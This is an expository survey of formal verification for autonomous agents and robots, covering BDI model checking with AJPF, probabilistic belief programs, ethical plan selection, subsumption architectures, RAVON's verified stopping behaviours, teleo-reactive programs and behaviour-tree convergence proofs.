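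The length of the formula caused this last difficulty. AJPF turns a formula into an automaton, a machine that follows a run and detects whether it breaks the formula, and then searches the program and the automaton together. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The formula has to include the assumptions about repairs once for each thruster, and with three thrusters the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time.

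### Why the numbers grow so fast

If an agent has n percepts that may each be present or absent, it can receive 2ⁿ combinations at each step. Three percepts give 8 combinations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Over k steps there are 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences.

In the satellite checks, each possible percept doubled the number of combinations the agent could receive. Without thruster failures there were two percepts, one for being close to the middle position and one containing a route there, which made four combinations. With one thruster that could fail there were four percepts and 16 combinations, and with three there were eight percepts and 256 combinations. Three steps with eight percepts allow almost 17 million sequences. AJPF visited only 16,609 states because many sequences lead to the same state, and it searches onward from each state only once.

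Abstraction keeps n small. The agent uses position data only to check whether the satellite is close to its assigned place, so a single yes-or-no percept replaces the coordinates. The agent also passes on the name of each route without inspecting it, so the team used one placeholder name for all routes.

A coarse abstraction of this kind usually adds runs that could not happen. For example, a satellite might be told that it has arrived and, one step later, that it has not, although no real satellite could move that fast. The extra runs can cause false alarms but not missed faults, because a property that holds in all the runs also holds in the real ones.

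Some of the other simplifications can hide faults because they remove runs from the check. The check of thruster x does not cover a satellite whose y thruster fails. The team also let percepts change only when the agent acted, because they assumed that reasoning is instantaneous and only actions take time. For the invoice agent, the check would then miss the case where the e-mail arrives late. An agent that has received only the approval has nothing to do, so it never acts, and the e-mail never arrives in the check.

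Groups of agents make the problem worse, because their states multiply. A leader with 1,381 states and four followers with 472 each could have tens of trillions of joint states. Dennis and colleagues avoided most of this by checking one agent at a time. For the leader, they assumed that every follower it instructs eventually reports back. For the follower, they proved that it eventually believes it has sent its report, provided that it receives a route and the route works. A short logical argument combines the two results to show that, if messages also arrive, the leader eventually believes that the line has formed. All the followers run the same code, so the work consists of one small check for each position in the line.

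The team worked out which messages an agent might receive by reading the code of the other agents, so the result does not cover corrupted messages, unknown agents or malicious ones. The team also left thruster failures out of the group checks to save time.

### Handing the search to a faster checker

AJPF is slow because it runs a Java program that runs another program, and it repeats this for every new property. In the earliest substantial work on checking BDI programs, researchers instead defined AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak, and translated its programs into the input language of SPIN, a fast general-purpose model checker. Yang and Holvoet cite one property that took 65 seconds to check in SPIN and nine hours in AJPF, about 500 times as long.

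SPIN is fast, but it checks a translation of the program rather than the program that will run. Yang and Holvoet note that the translation is hard to follow. A mistake in it could lead SPIN to prove something false about the agent. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, says that the restrictions and translations make the method harder to apply, even where software does most of the translating.

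A compromise is to let AJPF run the program once, record the graph of states, and export it to a faster checker that verifies the properties. Dennis and colleagues mention exports to SPIN and two other tools. The graph still comes from the agent's own code, but AJPF still has to do the work of building it. According to Yang and Holvoet, the largest example in the published comparison had only 408 states.

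Brahms is a language for modelling teams whose activities take time. Two groups of researchers have rewritten it in Java. One exports directly to SPIN, and the other uses Java PathFinder to generate a model that SPIN then checks.

GOAL, a BDI language built around declarative goals, has a checker that uses the language's interpreter to generate states. In an experiment with a single agent stacking blocks, the checker was faster than AJPF and one other tool. But it has no technique for reducing the number of states, and its developers have validated it only on single agents.

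Yang and Holvoet built a translator for vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for specifying decisions in which safety matters. A vGOAL state consists of each agent's beliefs and the goals it is currently working on. The translator starts from the initial state, uses the vGOAL interpreter to compute every possible next state, and continues until it finds no new states. Because an agent may have a long queue of goals, the translator reuses the decisions it has already computed for a state when only the next goal in the queue has changed. It then passes the resulting graph of states to NuSMV, which checks whether properties hold in all runs or in some runs, or to Storm, which computes probabilities.

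Yang and Holvoet offer a proof that the graph and the specification are bisimilar, meaning that every step of one can be matched by a step of the other, with the same facts true at each stage. The checker's answer about the graph is therefore also true of the specification. They tried the method on a logistics system with three mobile robots. They also say that the vGOAL interpreter makes safe decisions without external verification if the specification is "sound", which they define as achieving all its goals and always leading to safe decisions. Somebody therefore still has to establish that a given specification is sound, and the model checkers can help with that.

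Theorem proving describes the agent's possible runs with a logical formula and derives the property from that formula. Because it does not enumerate states, it can in principle deal with an unlimited number of invoices. Costantini mentions CASLve, a verification environment of this kind for a logic-based agent language, and notes that such proofs often need a person to guide them.

Verification speed matters most when programs change. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose a Mars rover that would notice when one of its actions keeps failing and repair its plans. They assume that the rover would have to be verified again after each such change, though they hope to find cases where a replacement action makes this unnecessary. Costantini argues that some properties of agents that learn are difficult or impossible to check in advance, even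 if the check is repeated after each piece of learning. She proposes that these agents also check themselves while they run.

### What happens when beliefs come in degrees

So far an agent either believes that a thruster is broken or does not. Real sensors are often wrong, and an engineer may know roughly how often. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove, for example, that if sensor data are correct 98 per cent of the time and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. Storm can already handle vGOAL actions that succeed with a given probability. Agents whose beliefs are probabilities are much harder to verify.

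Liu and Lakemeyer study this problem for belief programs in *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022). Belief programs come from GOLOG, a family of robot-control languages, rather than from the BDI tradition, but their tests also refer to what the agent believes. For example, a belief program might have a robot keep moving east until it is certain that it has reached the coffee.

In the example, the coffee is at position 2 on a line. The robot believes it is equally likely to be at position 0 or 1. When it tries to move one unit east, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays where it is. Its sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 when the robot is at position 2 and 0.1 when it is one unit away, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect.

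Suppose the robot starts at position 0. It moves to position 1 with probability 0.5, and there the sensor wrongly reports coffee with probability 0.1. The probability that the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee is therefore 0.05, and in all of those cases it is mistaken. If it starts further west, the probability is zero. Since the program's description specifies only that the robot starts at 0 or somewhere to the west, the claim that the probability is at least 0.05 is false of the program as a whole.

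Two steps are easy to work through, but Liu and Lakemeyer prove that the general problem, with no limit on the number of steps, is undecidable. No algorithm can give the right answer for every belief program and every property. Their proof starts from probabilistic automata, which are simple machines that read a word letter by letter and move at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine and every threshold probability, whether some word takes the machine to an accepting state with at least that probability.

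A belief program can imitate the machine. The program has one action for each letter, and the robot cannot observe which state an action leads to. After any series of actions, the robot's degree of belief that it is in an accepting state equals the machine's probability of being in one. The program continues until this belief reaches the threshold. An algorithm that could tell whether the program might ever stop would also solve the problem about the machine, so no such algorithm exists.

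Restricting the programs does not help much. The first theorem holds even if each action has the same effect in every state, as long as its probabilities may vary. The second holds even if the probabilities are fixed, which rules out sensing, as long as the effects may depend on the state. It is still not known whether the problem becomes decidable when both are fixed.

The problem becomes decidable if the property concerns only a given number of steps, k, and does not put one probability statement inside another. The robot may start in infinitely many situations, but only finitely many differences between them can matter within k steps. Liu and Lakemeyer group the situations by those differences, build one finite model for each group, and run an existing probabilistic checker on the models. For the invoice agent, this would again be a reason to specify "paid within 30 days" rather than "eventually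 paid".

These results do not apply to AJPF because it requires finitely many states and yes-or-no beliefs. An engineer who uses it must decide in advance how much evidence the agent needs before it believes that a thruster is broken, and the proof does not cover that decision.

### Proving that an agent chooses the least bad plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers agents that may have only bad options to choose from. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting system, ETHAN, in which a separate planner proposes several plans and a BDI agent selects one.

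The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate. In the case study on unmanned aircraft, the labels recorded what kind of collision a plan might cause and whether it broke the Rules of the Air. An ethical policy, chosen to suit the context, then ranks the plans by the principles they violate. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the policy as a total order on the principles, which means that one of any two principles is always worse to violate than the other.

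Suppose an aircraft loses power, and the policy ranks hitting people as worst, then damaging property, then breaking a Rule of the Air. The planner can propose landing in a crowded field, a car park or a restricted airfield. The agent should choose the airfield whenever it is available, the car park if the airfield is not, and the crowded field only if it is the sole option. There are eight possible combinations of available plans, including having none, and a model checker can try them all. Dennis and Fisher report that their verification of a landing case covered every combination in this way.

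The team proved that the agent selected a plan that violated a principle only if all the other available plans were worse. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) states the property in terms of the agent's knowledge. The agent never carries out a plan that it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the "least unethical" one. The paper also applies the AJPF approach to a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the likely outcome of each action a robot could take and selects the most ethical action.

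This result is stronger than one based on a list of forbidden actions, because it also covers emergencies in which every action is on the list. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites it to support a general recommendation that BDI agents or similar symbolic programs should make an autonomous system's main decisions. But the proof does not show that the planner's labels are correct. If the planner overlooks the people in the car park, the agent will choose the car park without violating the theorem.

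Two recent works on machine ethics continue this line of research but do not check BDI programs. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents risk-based ethical decisions as Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, and verifies the nets. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. It also describes logics that combine time with obligation, permission and prohibition, which Priya and Rao have used to specify fairness and explainability. Such logics can state that some actions are forbidden in all circumstances, which a ranking of plans cannot do because one of the available plans always comes out as the least bad.

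The ranking is the hardest part to justify. Dennis and Fisher point out that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they do not believe that asking the people affected for their values is enough to guarantee that a system is correct. If two airlines ranked the same principles in opposite orders, AJPF could prove that each airline's aircraft obeyed that airline's ranking.

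## What does a subsumption design guarantee?

In a subsumption robot, several behaviours issue commands at the same time, and the wiring between them determines which command reaches the motors. A proof about the robot therefore has to be about the wiring. A BDI agent can choose the least bad plan because it compares plans before it acts, which a subsumption robot does not do.

In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control system into layers according to what the robot should achieve. The usual design at the time passed information through a chain of stages (sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control), all of which had to exist before the robot could do anything. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) and wandering without hitting things (level 1) up to reasoning about how objects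 behave (level 7). He built a complete control system for level 0, debugged it and never altered it again. Each further layer could read data from the layers below it and inject data into them.

### Machines, wires and timers

A layer consists of modules. Each module is a finite-state machine, a simple program that is always in one of a few named states. Every module Brooks wrote needed fewer than sixteen states. He also added variables and timers to the machines. In each state, a module sends a message, changes a variable, branches on a condition, or waits until a message arrives or a set time has passed.

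Modules communicate only through wires. They share no memory, each runs at its own pace, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. An input line holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites an unread one. Brooks says messages get lost "quite often".

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by suppressing a module's input or inhibiting its output. In suppression, a message from the higher layer replaces the usual input messages and blocks them for a fixed time. Inhibition blocks output messages for a fixed time without replacing them.

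### One encounter with an obstacle

Brooks's robot had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and, at level 0, two ways of avoiding contact. If the repulsive force computed from all the objects on the sonar map was large, the Runaway module sent the Turn module a command to move away. If the Collide module detected an object straight ahead, it sent a halt signal to Forward, the module that drove the robot.

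Level 1 adds Wander, which produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which combines that heading with the repulsive force and sends the result to Turn. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input of Turn.

Suppose the robot is crossing a room with both layers running, and somebody puts a box in its path.

1. Wander has issued a heading towards the far wall. With nothing nearby, Avoid passed it on almost unchanged, Turn pointed the robot that way, and Forward is now driving.
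2. The next sonar map shows the box, and the repulsive force grows.
3. Runaway sends a command to move away. The command has no effect if Avoid's suppression is still in force, and Turn ignores new headings while the robot is moving anyway.
4. Collide detects the box straight ahead and sends the halt signal. Forward stops the robot.
5. The stop resets Turn. When Wander produces its next heading, Avoid bends it away from the box and the robot sets off again. If the suppression runs out first, Runaway moves the robot away.

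The halt signal prevents the collision, and level 1 has no wire that could block it.

### What follows from the wiring

A halt signal takes a short path from sensor to brake, passing from Sonar through Collide to Forward without waiting for a planner. Lost messages do little harm here, because only another halt signal can overwrite a halt signal. But Brooks gives no maximum delay, so nobody can calculate a stopping distance from the wiring alone. He concedes that the robot is "not invincible" and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. The robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although he adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

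The lower layers also keep running if a higher one stops sending messages. If a suppressing module sends its last message at time t, and each message suppresses for a period d, the lower layer's commands get through again after t + d. This guarantee applies only when the module stops sending. A faulty module that repeats a bad command more often than once every d blocks the lower layer's commands indefinitely. On a later six-legged robot of Brooks's, suppression lasted two clock ticks and a module could send a message on every tick, so one module could control a wire for as long as it kept sending.

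### A two-line counterexample

Brooks defined the levels of competence so that each includes the ones before it. A robot that wanders without hitting things also avoids contact. This is a requirement on the finished robot, and the wiring does not enforce it. Consider a robot with one motor line and two layers:

> layer 0: near → stop
>
> layer 1: goal → forward, suppressing layer 0

Here "near" means that an obstacle is within the stopping distance, and "goal" means that the robot has detected a place to head for. Layer 0 by itself satisfies □(near → stop). When layer 1 is added and a chair within the stopping distance stands between the robot and its goal, both conditions are true. Layer 1 then suppresses the stop command, and the motors receive "forward". The combined robot violates the formula even though layer 0 is unchanged. An invoice agent would fail in the same way if a lower layer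 held back unapproved invoices and a higher layer paid everything overdue.

Reversing the priority repairs the design:

> near → stop, suppressing all other commands
>
> goal → forward

Whenever an obstacle is near, the "stop" command reaches the motors, whatever the other layers send. The proof doesn't depend on what those layers do, so it remains valid when a developer adds more of them, as long as none can suppress the stop command or reach the motors by another wire.

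Keeping the original order and letting layer 1 act only if no obstacle is near can fail, because Brooks's suppression runs on a timer instead of ending immediately. If layer 1 sent "forward" a moment before the chair appeared, that message would suppress layer 0 for the rest of the period. The BDI invoice agent has a similar weakness because there is a delay between its guard test and its payment.

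Another solution is to override an earlier signal. In Brooks's level 2, a path-planning module's heading replaces Wander's as the input to Avoid. The planner sets the robot's direction, but Avoid still adjusts every heading before it reaches the motors. None of these solutions ensures that the robot reaches its goal. Brooks reports that the robot sometimes chose a goal behind a wall because of a sonar error, and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. It stayed there until another module detected that it was idle and started a new search.

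Published descriptions do not always make the priority order clear. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) summarises a later paper by Brooks about a robot with the same three layers, in which each layer is active only if the layer below is not busy. That would be the repaired order, but in the 1986 wiring Avoid suppresses Runaway even when Runaway has a command to send.

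### Giving the design an exact meaning

Brooks introduced the design in words, diagrams and fragments of Lisp. In *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system*, Trojanek (2013) points out that Brooks never formally specified what the machines do. For example, Brooks writes that several suppressing wires reaching the same input are "essentially OR-ed together", which does not specify what the module receives when two wires carry different headings.

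Trojanek defined the permitted parts and connections precisely enough for a tool to check a wiring diagram and generate the outline of a program. One of his rules allows a module to intercept signals only on its own layer or a lower one, so a stop behaviour on layer 0 cannot override a behaviour on layer 1. A designer who wants the stop behaviour to take priority has to put it on the top layer, even if it was built first. Trojanek's rules cover the structure of the network but leave the behaviour of each module to the programmer, so they cannot be used to prove that a robot stops. Other researchers have translated subsumption into behaviour trees, which show the priorities directly.

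In *Hybrid Program Verification for AFSM-based Sensory-Motor Control*, Gong (2006) built a finite model of a robot like Brooks's, with seven modules, on a 60-by-60-unit map with walls and obstacles in the corners. Wandering affects the model robot only when no obstacle is within sensor range, so avoidance has priority. A model checker confirmed that the robot never occupies the same position as a wall or obstacle. The check took 889 minutes and visited 27.3 million states. Gong then left out most of the wandering far from obstacles, reasoning that it could not lead to a collision, which reduced the check to 35 minutes and 12.9 million states.

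Gong's model robot moves exactly as commanded, whereas Brooks gave his simulated robot errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and movement. The property also covers only the robot's position at the end of each time step, so at the model's top speed of 10 units per step, the robot could clip an obstacle's corner between steps without violating the property. Gong left testing on a real robot to future work.

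*RoboArch* (Barnett, 2022) presents a notation for robot software that includes subsumption. In one example, a mail-delivery robot, the module that steers towards an office suppresses the velocity going into the Avoid module for 50 time units. The override comes before the avoidance, as in Brooks's level 2. Designs in this notation are meant to be translated into RoboChart, a language for robot controllers. RoboChart's meaning is defined in a process algebra, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages, and a model checker can work from that definition.

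Barnett works out the translation in detail for a different pattern, reactive skills, in which a central manager starts and stops the robot's skills. He checked 14 properties of a small obstacle-avoidance system. The ten about individual skills passed, in six seconds on average. Checking the four about the manager exhausted a server's two terabytes of memory after nearly seven hours, and three of them passed only once he had removed the skill that senses obstacles. These results suggest that even a small network would be hard to check as a whole, though they don't establish anything about suppression and its timers.

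### Stopping a 400-kilogram robot

RAVON is a four-wheeled off-road robot developed at the University of Kaiserslautern. It weighs 400 kg, is 2.35 m long and can drive at 3 m/s, so it could do serious damage if it failed to stop. In *Formal Verification of Safety Behaviours of the Outdoor Robot RAVON* (2007), Proetzsch, Berns and colleagues set out to prove that the robot's software slows it down and stops it when necessary.

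RAVON's control system belongs to the same family as subsumption, but it can blend commands as well as replace them. Each behaviour has an activity a between 0 and 1. Where behaviours compete, a fusion module averages their commands u, weighted by activity:

> output = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

One behaviour can also inhibit another. An inhibition of i multiplies the other behaviour's activity by 1 − i.

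Suppose the higher layers request 2 m/s, and a rock is close enough to give a slow-down behaviour an activity of 0.5. This behaviour outputs a velocity of zero and inhibits the module that carries the request, reducing that module's activity from 1 to 0.5. The combined output is the average of the two velocities weighted by activity, (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 1, or 1 m/s. If the rock comes closer and the slow-down behaviour's activity rises to 1, the request has no weight and the combined output is zero. The slow-down and stop behaviours act on the request just before it reaches the motors, so they have priority over everything above them.

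The team rewrote this part of the network in Quartz, a synchronous programming language. In Quartz, time advances in explicit steps, parallel parts of the program move forward together, and the same sequence of inputs always gives the same result. This avoids the uncertainty of Brooks's modules, which run at their own pace and lose messages. The team then used a model checker to prove eight properties, among them:

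- The output velocity is never higher than the requested velocity.
- If no obstacle is near and the robot is not tilting too far, the output equals the request.
- If the camera or the laser scanner reports an obstacle within the stopping distance, the output is zero. The same holds if the robot rolls or pitches beyond a limit.
- If the robot is at full speed and its roll angle is moderately high, it slows down without stopping.

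In the notation used earlier, the stopping property for the scanner is

> □(scanner_distance ≤ STOP_DISTANCE → output_velocity = 0)

The second property in the list excludes a controller that satisfies the stopping properties by never moving.

An "if … then" property can also be vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because the "if" part is never true. For example, if a programming error kept the scanner distance from ever falling to the stopping distance, the formula would be true however badly the robot behaved near obstacles. To rule this out, the team also checked, for each such formula, that at least one run reaches a state where the "if" part is true.

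The model checker could not handle floating-point numbers, the usual format for velocities and distances, so the Quartz program uses whole numbers with a fixed number of bits. With 3 bits there were 1,024 reachable states, and the check took 0.95 seconds. With 8 bits there were 33.6 million, and it took 8.85 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The time grew slowly because the checker was symbolic, meaning that it represented large sets of states with compact diagrams instead of visiting the states one by one. AJPF took far longer to check the satellite agent, which had far fewer states, but it was executing a complete program and checking what the agent would eventually believe. The RAVON properties listed above only relate the inputs at one moment to the output at the same moment.

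Eight bits give 256 values, so if they covered distances up to 10 m, each step would be about 4 cm. A separate conversion turns sensor readings into these numbers before the verified program receives them. If the conversion rounded distances up, an obstacle just inside the stopping distance could appear to be outside it, and the proof would not reveal the error.

The team exported the verified program to C and ran it on the robot in place of the original code, with its output going directly to the motors. They conclude that slowing down and stopping are guaranteed to have the intended effect. That claim is stronger than the proof, which covers only the velocity the software commands. A robot travelling at 3 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² still covers 1.5 m before it stops, and may travel farther on a wet slope. The proof also does not cover a rock that neither the camera nor the scanner detects.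 For collisions, RAVON has bumpers connected directly to its emergency stop.

The team also used the checker to evaluate replacing the weighted average with a simpler rule that gives the most active behaviour full control. The checker showed that, depending on how they implemented the rule, the robot would either stop without slowing down first or sometimes drive faster than requested.

### Networks of hundreds of behaviours

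The verified part of RAVON controls only its velocity. Steering, evading obstacles and backing out of dead ends remained unverified, and Proetzsch and colleagues expected the number of states to make the rest very hard to check. RAVON's network has more than 400 components, according to Kiekbusch's *Analysis and Verification of Complex Robot Systems using Behaviour-Based Control* (2016). Even if each component had only two states, the network would have about 10¹²⁰ combinations of states.

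In related work, *Tool-Assisted Verification of Behaviour Networks*, by Armbrust, Kiekbusch and colleagues, models behaviour networks as connected finite-state machines and automates part of the checking. It demonstrates the method on the control system of an autonomous excavator. Kiekbusch used timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. She also modelled the sensors and the robot's surroundings, so that a property could refer to an obstacle and not just to a sensor reading. This addresses one of the gaps in the earlier proof, but it makes the model larger. To keep the check manageable, she first removed the parts of the network that do not affect the property (slicing) and simplified the rest (abstraction). She still describes scalability as a big problem.

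### Does emergence help or hinder?

Brooks saw the interaction of simple behaviours as a strength. He writes, in a passage Müller quotes, that "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from the interactions of simpler non goal-directed behaviors". Müller objects to the word "emergent" for one of Brooks's examples, a robot that moves away from obstacles, because its makers designed it to do that.

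Proetzsch and colleagues say that emergence can produce suitable, unforeseen reactions to several influences at once, but makes the whole system hard to predict. Both claims seem right, but the evidence for useful emergence comes mostly from watching robots for a few hours at a time. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write one in advance for a reaction that nobody foresaw. Brooks held that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment. If so, a proof about that behaviour needs a model of both the robot and its environment.

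RAVON's designers avoided much of this difficulty by placing a small verified program between the rest of the network and the motors. Even if the other behaviours interact in ways that nobody has analysed, the commanded velocity will be zero when a sensor reports an obstacle within the stopping distance. This approach works only for requirements that the verified program can meet by itself, which include stopping the robot but not getting it to its destination.

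## Which reactive designs are proved to reach their goals?

RAVON's stopping rule concerns a single moment. Reaching a destination takes many steps, so a proof that the robot arrives needs a measure of progress, as most liveness proofs do. Researchers have found several ways to build such a measure into a reactive agent. An older approach guarantees only that the agent's internal signals are true and its reactions are quick.

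### Circuits whose signals are knowledge

A BDI agent's belief is an entry in a list, and it may be false. *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) proposes a situated-automata approach, in which a machine's knowledge depends on how its state is related to the state of the world. This approach needs no such list, whereas on the usual view a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from the sentences it stores.

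Let a be some part of the machine, such as a wire, and let a(s) be its value when the world is in state s. Then

> in state s, a carries the information that p ⟺ p is true in every possible world state s′ with a(s′) = a(s).

Suppose a wire in the invoice agent is on only when the manager has approved invoice 17. Whenever the wire is on, the agent knows about the approval. If a clerk can enter a false approval, the wire can be on when the manager has not approved the invoice, so it never carries the information that the manager has approved it, even when the approval is genuine.

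Knowledge in this sense is always true, because the actual state of the world is one of the states the definition covers. The agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is a problem for the BDI logics but not here, because the machine does not infer anything. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, point out that the definition satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even though the machine stores no formulas. They also show how to analyse what a digital machine knows, starting from its gates and delays.

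A designer can work in the other direction and compile a description into a circuit. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 survey page about their work, describes two programs for this. RULER builds the part of the agent that perceives. In Kaelbling's example, the programmer states that an input bit is on only when it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. If a second input bit comes on whenever the sun comes out, a suitable circuit is

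> wet_now = rain_bit OR (wet_before AND NOT sun_bit)

The ground is wet whenever the output is on. Either it is raining, so the ground is wet, or the output was already on and the sun has not come out since, so the ground is still wet. The output may be off when the ground is wet for some other reason, but the programmer did not ask for it to be on whenever the ground is wet.

All symbolic reasoning happens during compilation. At run time a signal passes through a fixed number of gates, so the reaction time has a provable limit. If the longest path had 30 gates, each with a delay of at most one nanosecond, the output would settle within 30 nanoseconds. Brooks gave no such limit for his robot.

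The other program, GAPPS, builds the part that acts. It takes a top-level goal and a set of rules about how goals can be achieved. From these it generates a program, which another step turns into a circuit. Whether the agent reaches its goal depends on those rules. If a rule wrongly states that sending a payment always gets an invoice paid, GAPPS compiles it the same way as a correct rule.

### Ordered rules that work back from the goal

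Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed a form of program in which the path to the goal is explicit. A teleo-reactive sequence is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition K and an action a:

> K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂, …, Kₘ → aₘ

The agent continuously checks the conditions from the top and carries out the action paired with the first true one. It stops that action as soon as a different condition becomes the first true one. K₁ is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. The programmer works backwards from K₁, asking at each stage what has to be true for some action to lead to a condition already on the list.

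For the invoice agent, let "logged_in" mean that the agent has an open session with the bank:

```
1   paid(x)                     ->  do nothing
2   approved(x) and logged_in   ->  pay(x)
3   approved(x)                 ->  log_in
4   true                        ->  ask_manager(x)
```

Only rule 2 makes payments, and it requires approval, so the agent satisfies precedence. If the manager could withdraw an approval, rule 2 would stop applying at once, whereas the AgentSpeak version could still pay because it might have tested its guard several steps earlier.

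Nilsson defined three properties of such a list:

- It has the regression property if each condition Kᵢ after the first is the weakest one under which aᵢ, if it continues, eventually makes some condition higher in the list true.
- It is complete if at least one condition is true in every situation. A last rule with the condition "true" ensures this.
- It is universal if it is complete and has the regression property.

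He wrote that it is "easy to see" that a universal sequence always achieves its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. The obvious proof uses the number of the first true rule as the measure of progress:

1. Because the list is complete, some rule i is the first whose condition is true.
2. If i = 1, the agent has reached the goal.
3. Otherwise the agent carries out aᵢ, which by the regression property eventually makes a condition with a lower number true.
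4. The number of the first true rule has therefore fallen. It is a whole number between 1 and m, so after at most m − 1 falls it is 1.

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) identifies a gap in step 3. The agent continues aᵢ only while Kᵢ is true, and the action may make Kᵢ false before achieving anything. A rule further down the list then takes over, so the active rule's number rises.

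The invoice agent fails in this way if the bank closes the session when it receives an order, takes an hour to carry the order out, and cancels any unfinished order at the next login. The agent sends the payment under rule 2 and loses its session. Rule 3 is now the first that applies, so the agent logs in, which cancels the payment. Rule 2 then applies again, and the agent sends a new order. It repeats this forever and never pays the supplier, even though its sensors are accurate, each action would have the intended effect if left to run, and the list is universal by Nilsson's definition.

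Colledanchise and Ögren repair the theorem by strengthening the regression property: aᵢ must make a higher condition true without ever making Kᵢ false on the way. For the invoice agent, this means changing one rule:

```
2   approved(x) and (logged_in or pending(x))   ->  pay(x)
```

Here "pending" means that the bank has an unfinished order for x, and pay(x) sends an order only if none is pending. Rule 2 now applies until the bank has paid. This makes step 3 of the proof valid, because the rule number cannot rise while an action is under way. It may fall sooner than expected if another condition higher in the list comes true, but that only helps.

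The proof still assumes that the bank carries out a pending order and that asking the manager leads to approval. If the manager rejects an invoice, rule 4 remains the first rule that applies, so the agent keeps asking. The proof also assumes that the agent evaluates the conditions without delay. Nilsson recommended his programs only where events are slow compared with the time needed to compute the conditions.

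He expected occasional setbacks to only delay the agent, provided the environment does not block its actions "too often". He chose not to define "too often", but later work on behaviour trees gives a figure.

### Behaviour trees

Programmers in the computer games industry developed behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists adopted them later. At regular intervals, the root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick, which passes down through the branches. A node that receives a tick returns one of three results: Success, Failure or Running. The leaves are conditions and actions, and two kinds of node do most of the work of combining them:

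- A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that returns Failure or Running. It returns Success only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but stops at the first that returns Success or Running. It returns Failure only if all of them fail.

The invoice agent could use the tree

> Sequence( Fallback(approved?, ask manager), Fallback(paid?, pay) )

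If the manager has not approved the invoice, the first fallback requests approval and returns Running, so the tick never reaches the payment. Once the approval arrives, the next tick reaches the second fallback. Every tick starts from the root, so the tree rechecks the approval each time.

Colledanchise and Ögren call a behavior tree finite-time successful if, from every starting state in a region R′, it returns Success within a fixed time τ and the state stays in R′ until then. They prove that, under certain conditions, combinations of finite-time successful trees are also finite-time successful. S denotes the set of states in which a tree returns Success.

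> Sequence(T₁, T₂) succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂ if S₁ = R₂′ ∪ S₂.
>
> Fallback(T₁, T₂) succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂ if S₂ ⊂ R₁′, and T₁ can succeed from every state in which it runs.

Suppose a robot has to open a door and then go through it. A behavior tree that arranges these actions as a sequence works only if trying to go through never undoes the opening, for example by knocking the door shut while the robot is still outside. A tree that arranges them as a fallback has the robot try to go through first and open the door if it can't. Once the door is open, going through can succeed, so the robot returns to the first option. Colledanchise and Ögren consider the fallback's conditions easier to meet in practice.

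They apply the result to a humanoid robot that has to walk home but may be sitting or lying down. The tree tries walking first, then standing up, then sitting up. Each backup leads to a posture from which the option before it can run, so the robot gets home within 24 seconds, the sum of the limits for walking (10 seconds), standing up (4) and sitting up (10). The bound is loose because walking takes at most 5 seconds in their model, where the robot covers at most half a metre at 0.1 metres per second.

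*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) gives a more general theorem. It divides the states into N regions according to which subtree is in control. The tree succeeds within Nτ if the regions can be numbered so that no subtree returns the system to a lower-numbered region, and the system never stays in a region longer than τ, since there are only N regions to pass through. This is the same counting argument as for teleo-reactive rules, with the numbers rising instead of falling.

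A designer can use the theorem to work out what each controller must preserve. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to get to a safe area, put an object in its place and then go to a charger. The controller that moves the object must keep the robot in the safe area, and the controller that drives to the charger must do the same and also leave the object where it is.

They also report a version with probabilities. If each change of region is in the right direction with probability at least p, and p is above zero, the tree eventually succeeds with probability 1. For N regions, the expected number of changes is at most N/pᴺ. This bound is about 6 for four regions and p = 0.9, and 10,240 for ten regions and p = 0.5. The result also answers Nilsson's question, since any teleo-reactive sequence can be rewritten as a behaviour tree. With many rules and frequent setbacks, however, success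 may take too long to be useful.

All these results cover a limited set of starting states, and *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) notes that there is no guarantee outside that set. The theorems do not depend on how the controllers were produced. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses the convergence conditions to constrain controllers that learn by trial and error. Success is then guaranteed if the learned controllers respect the constraints.

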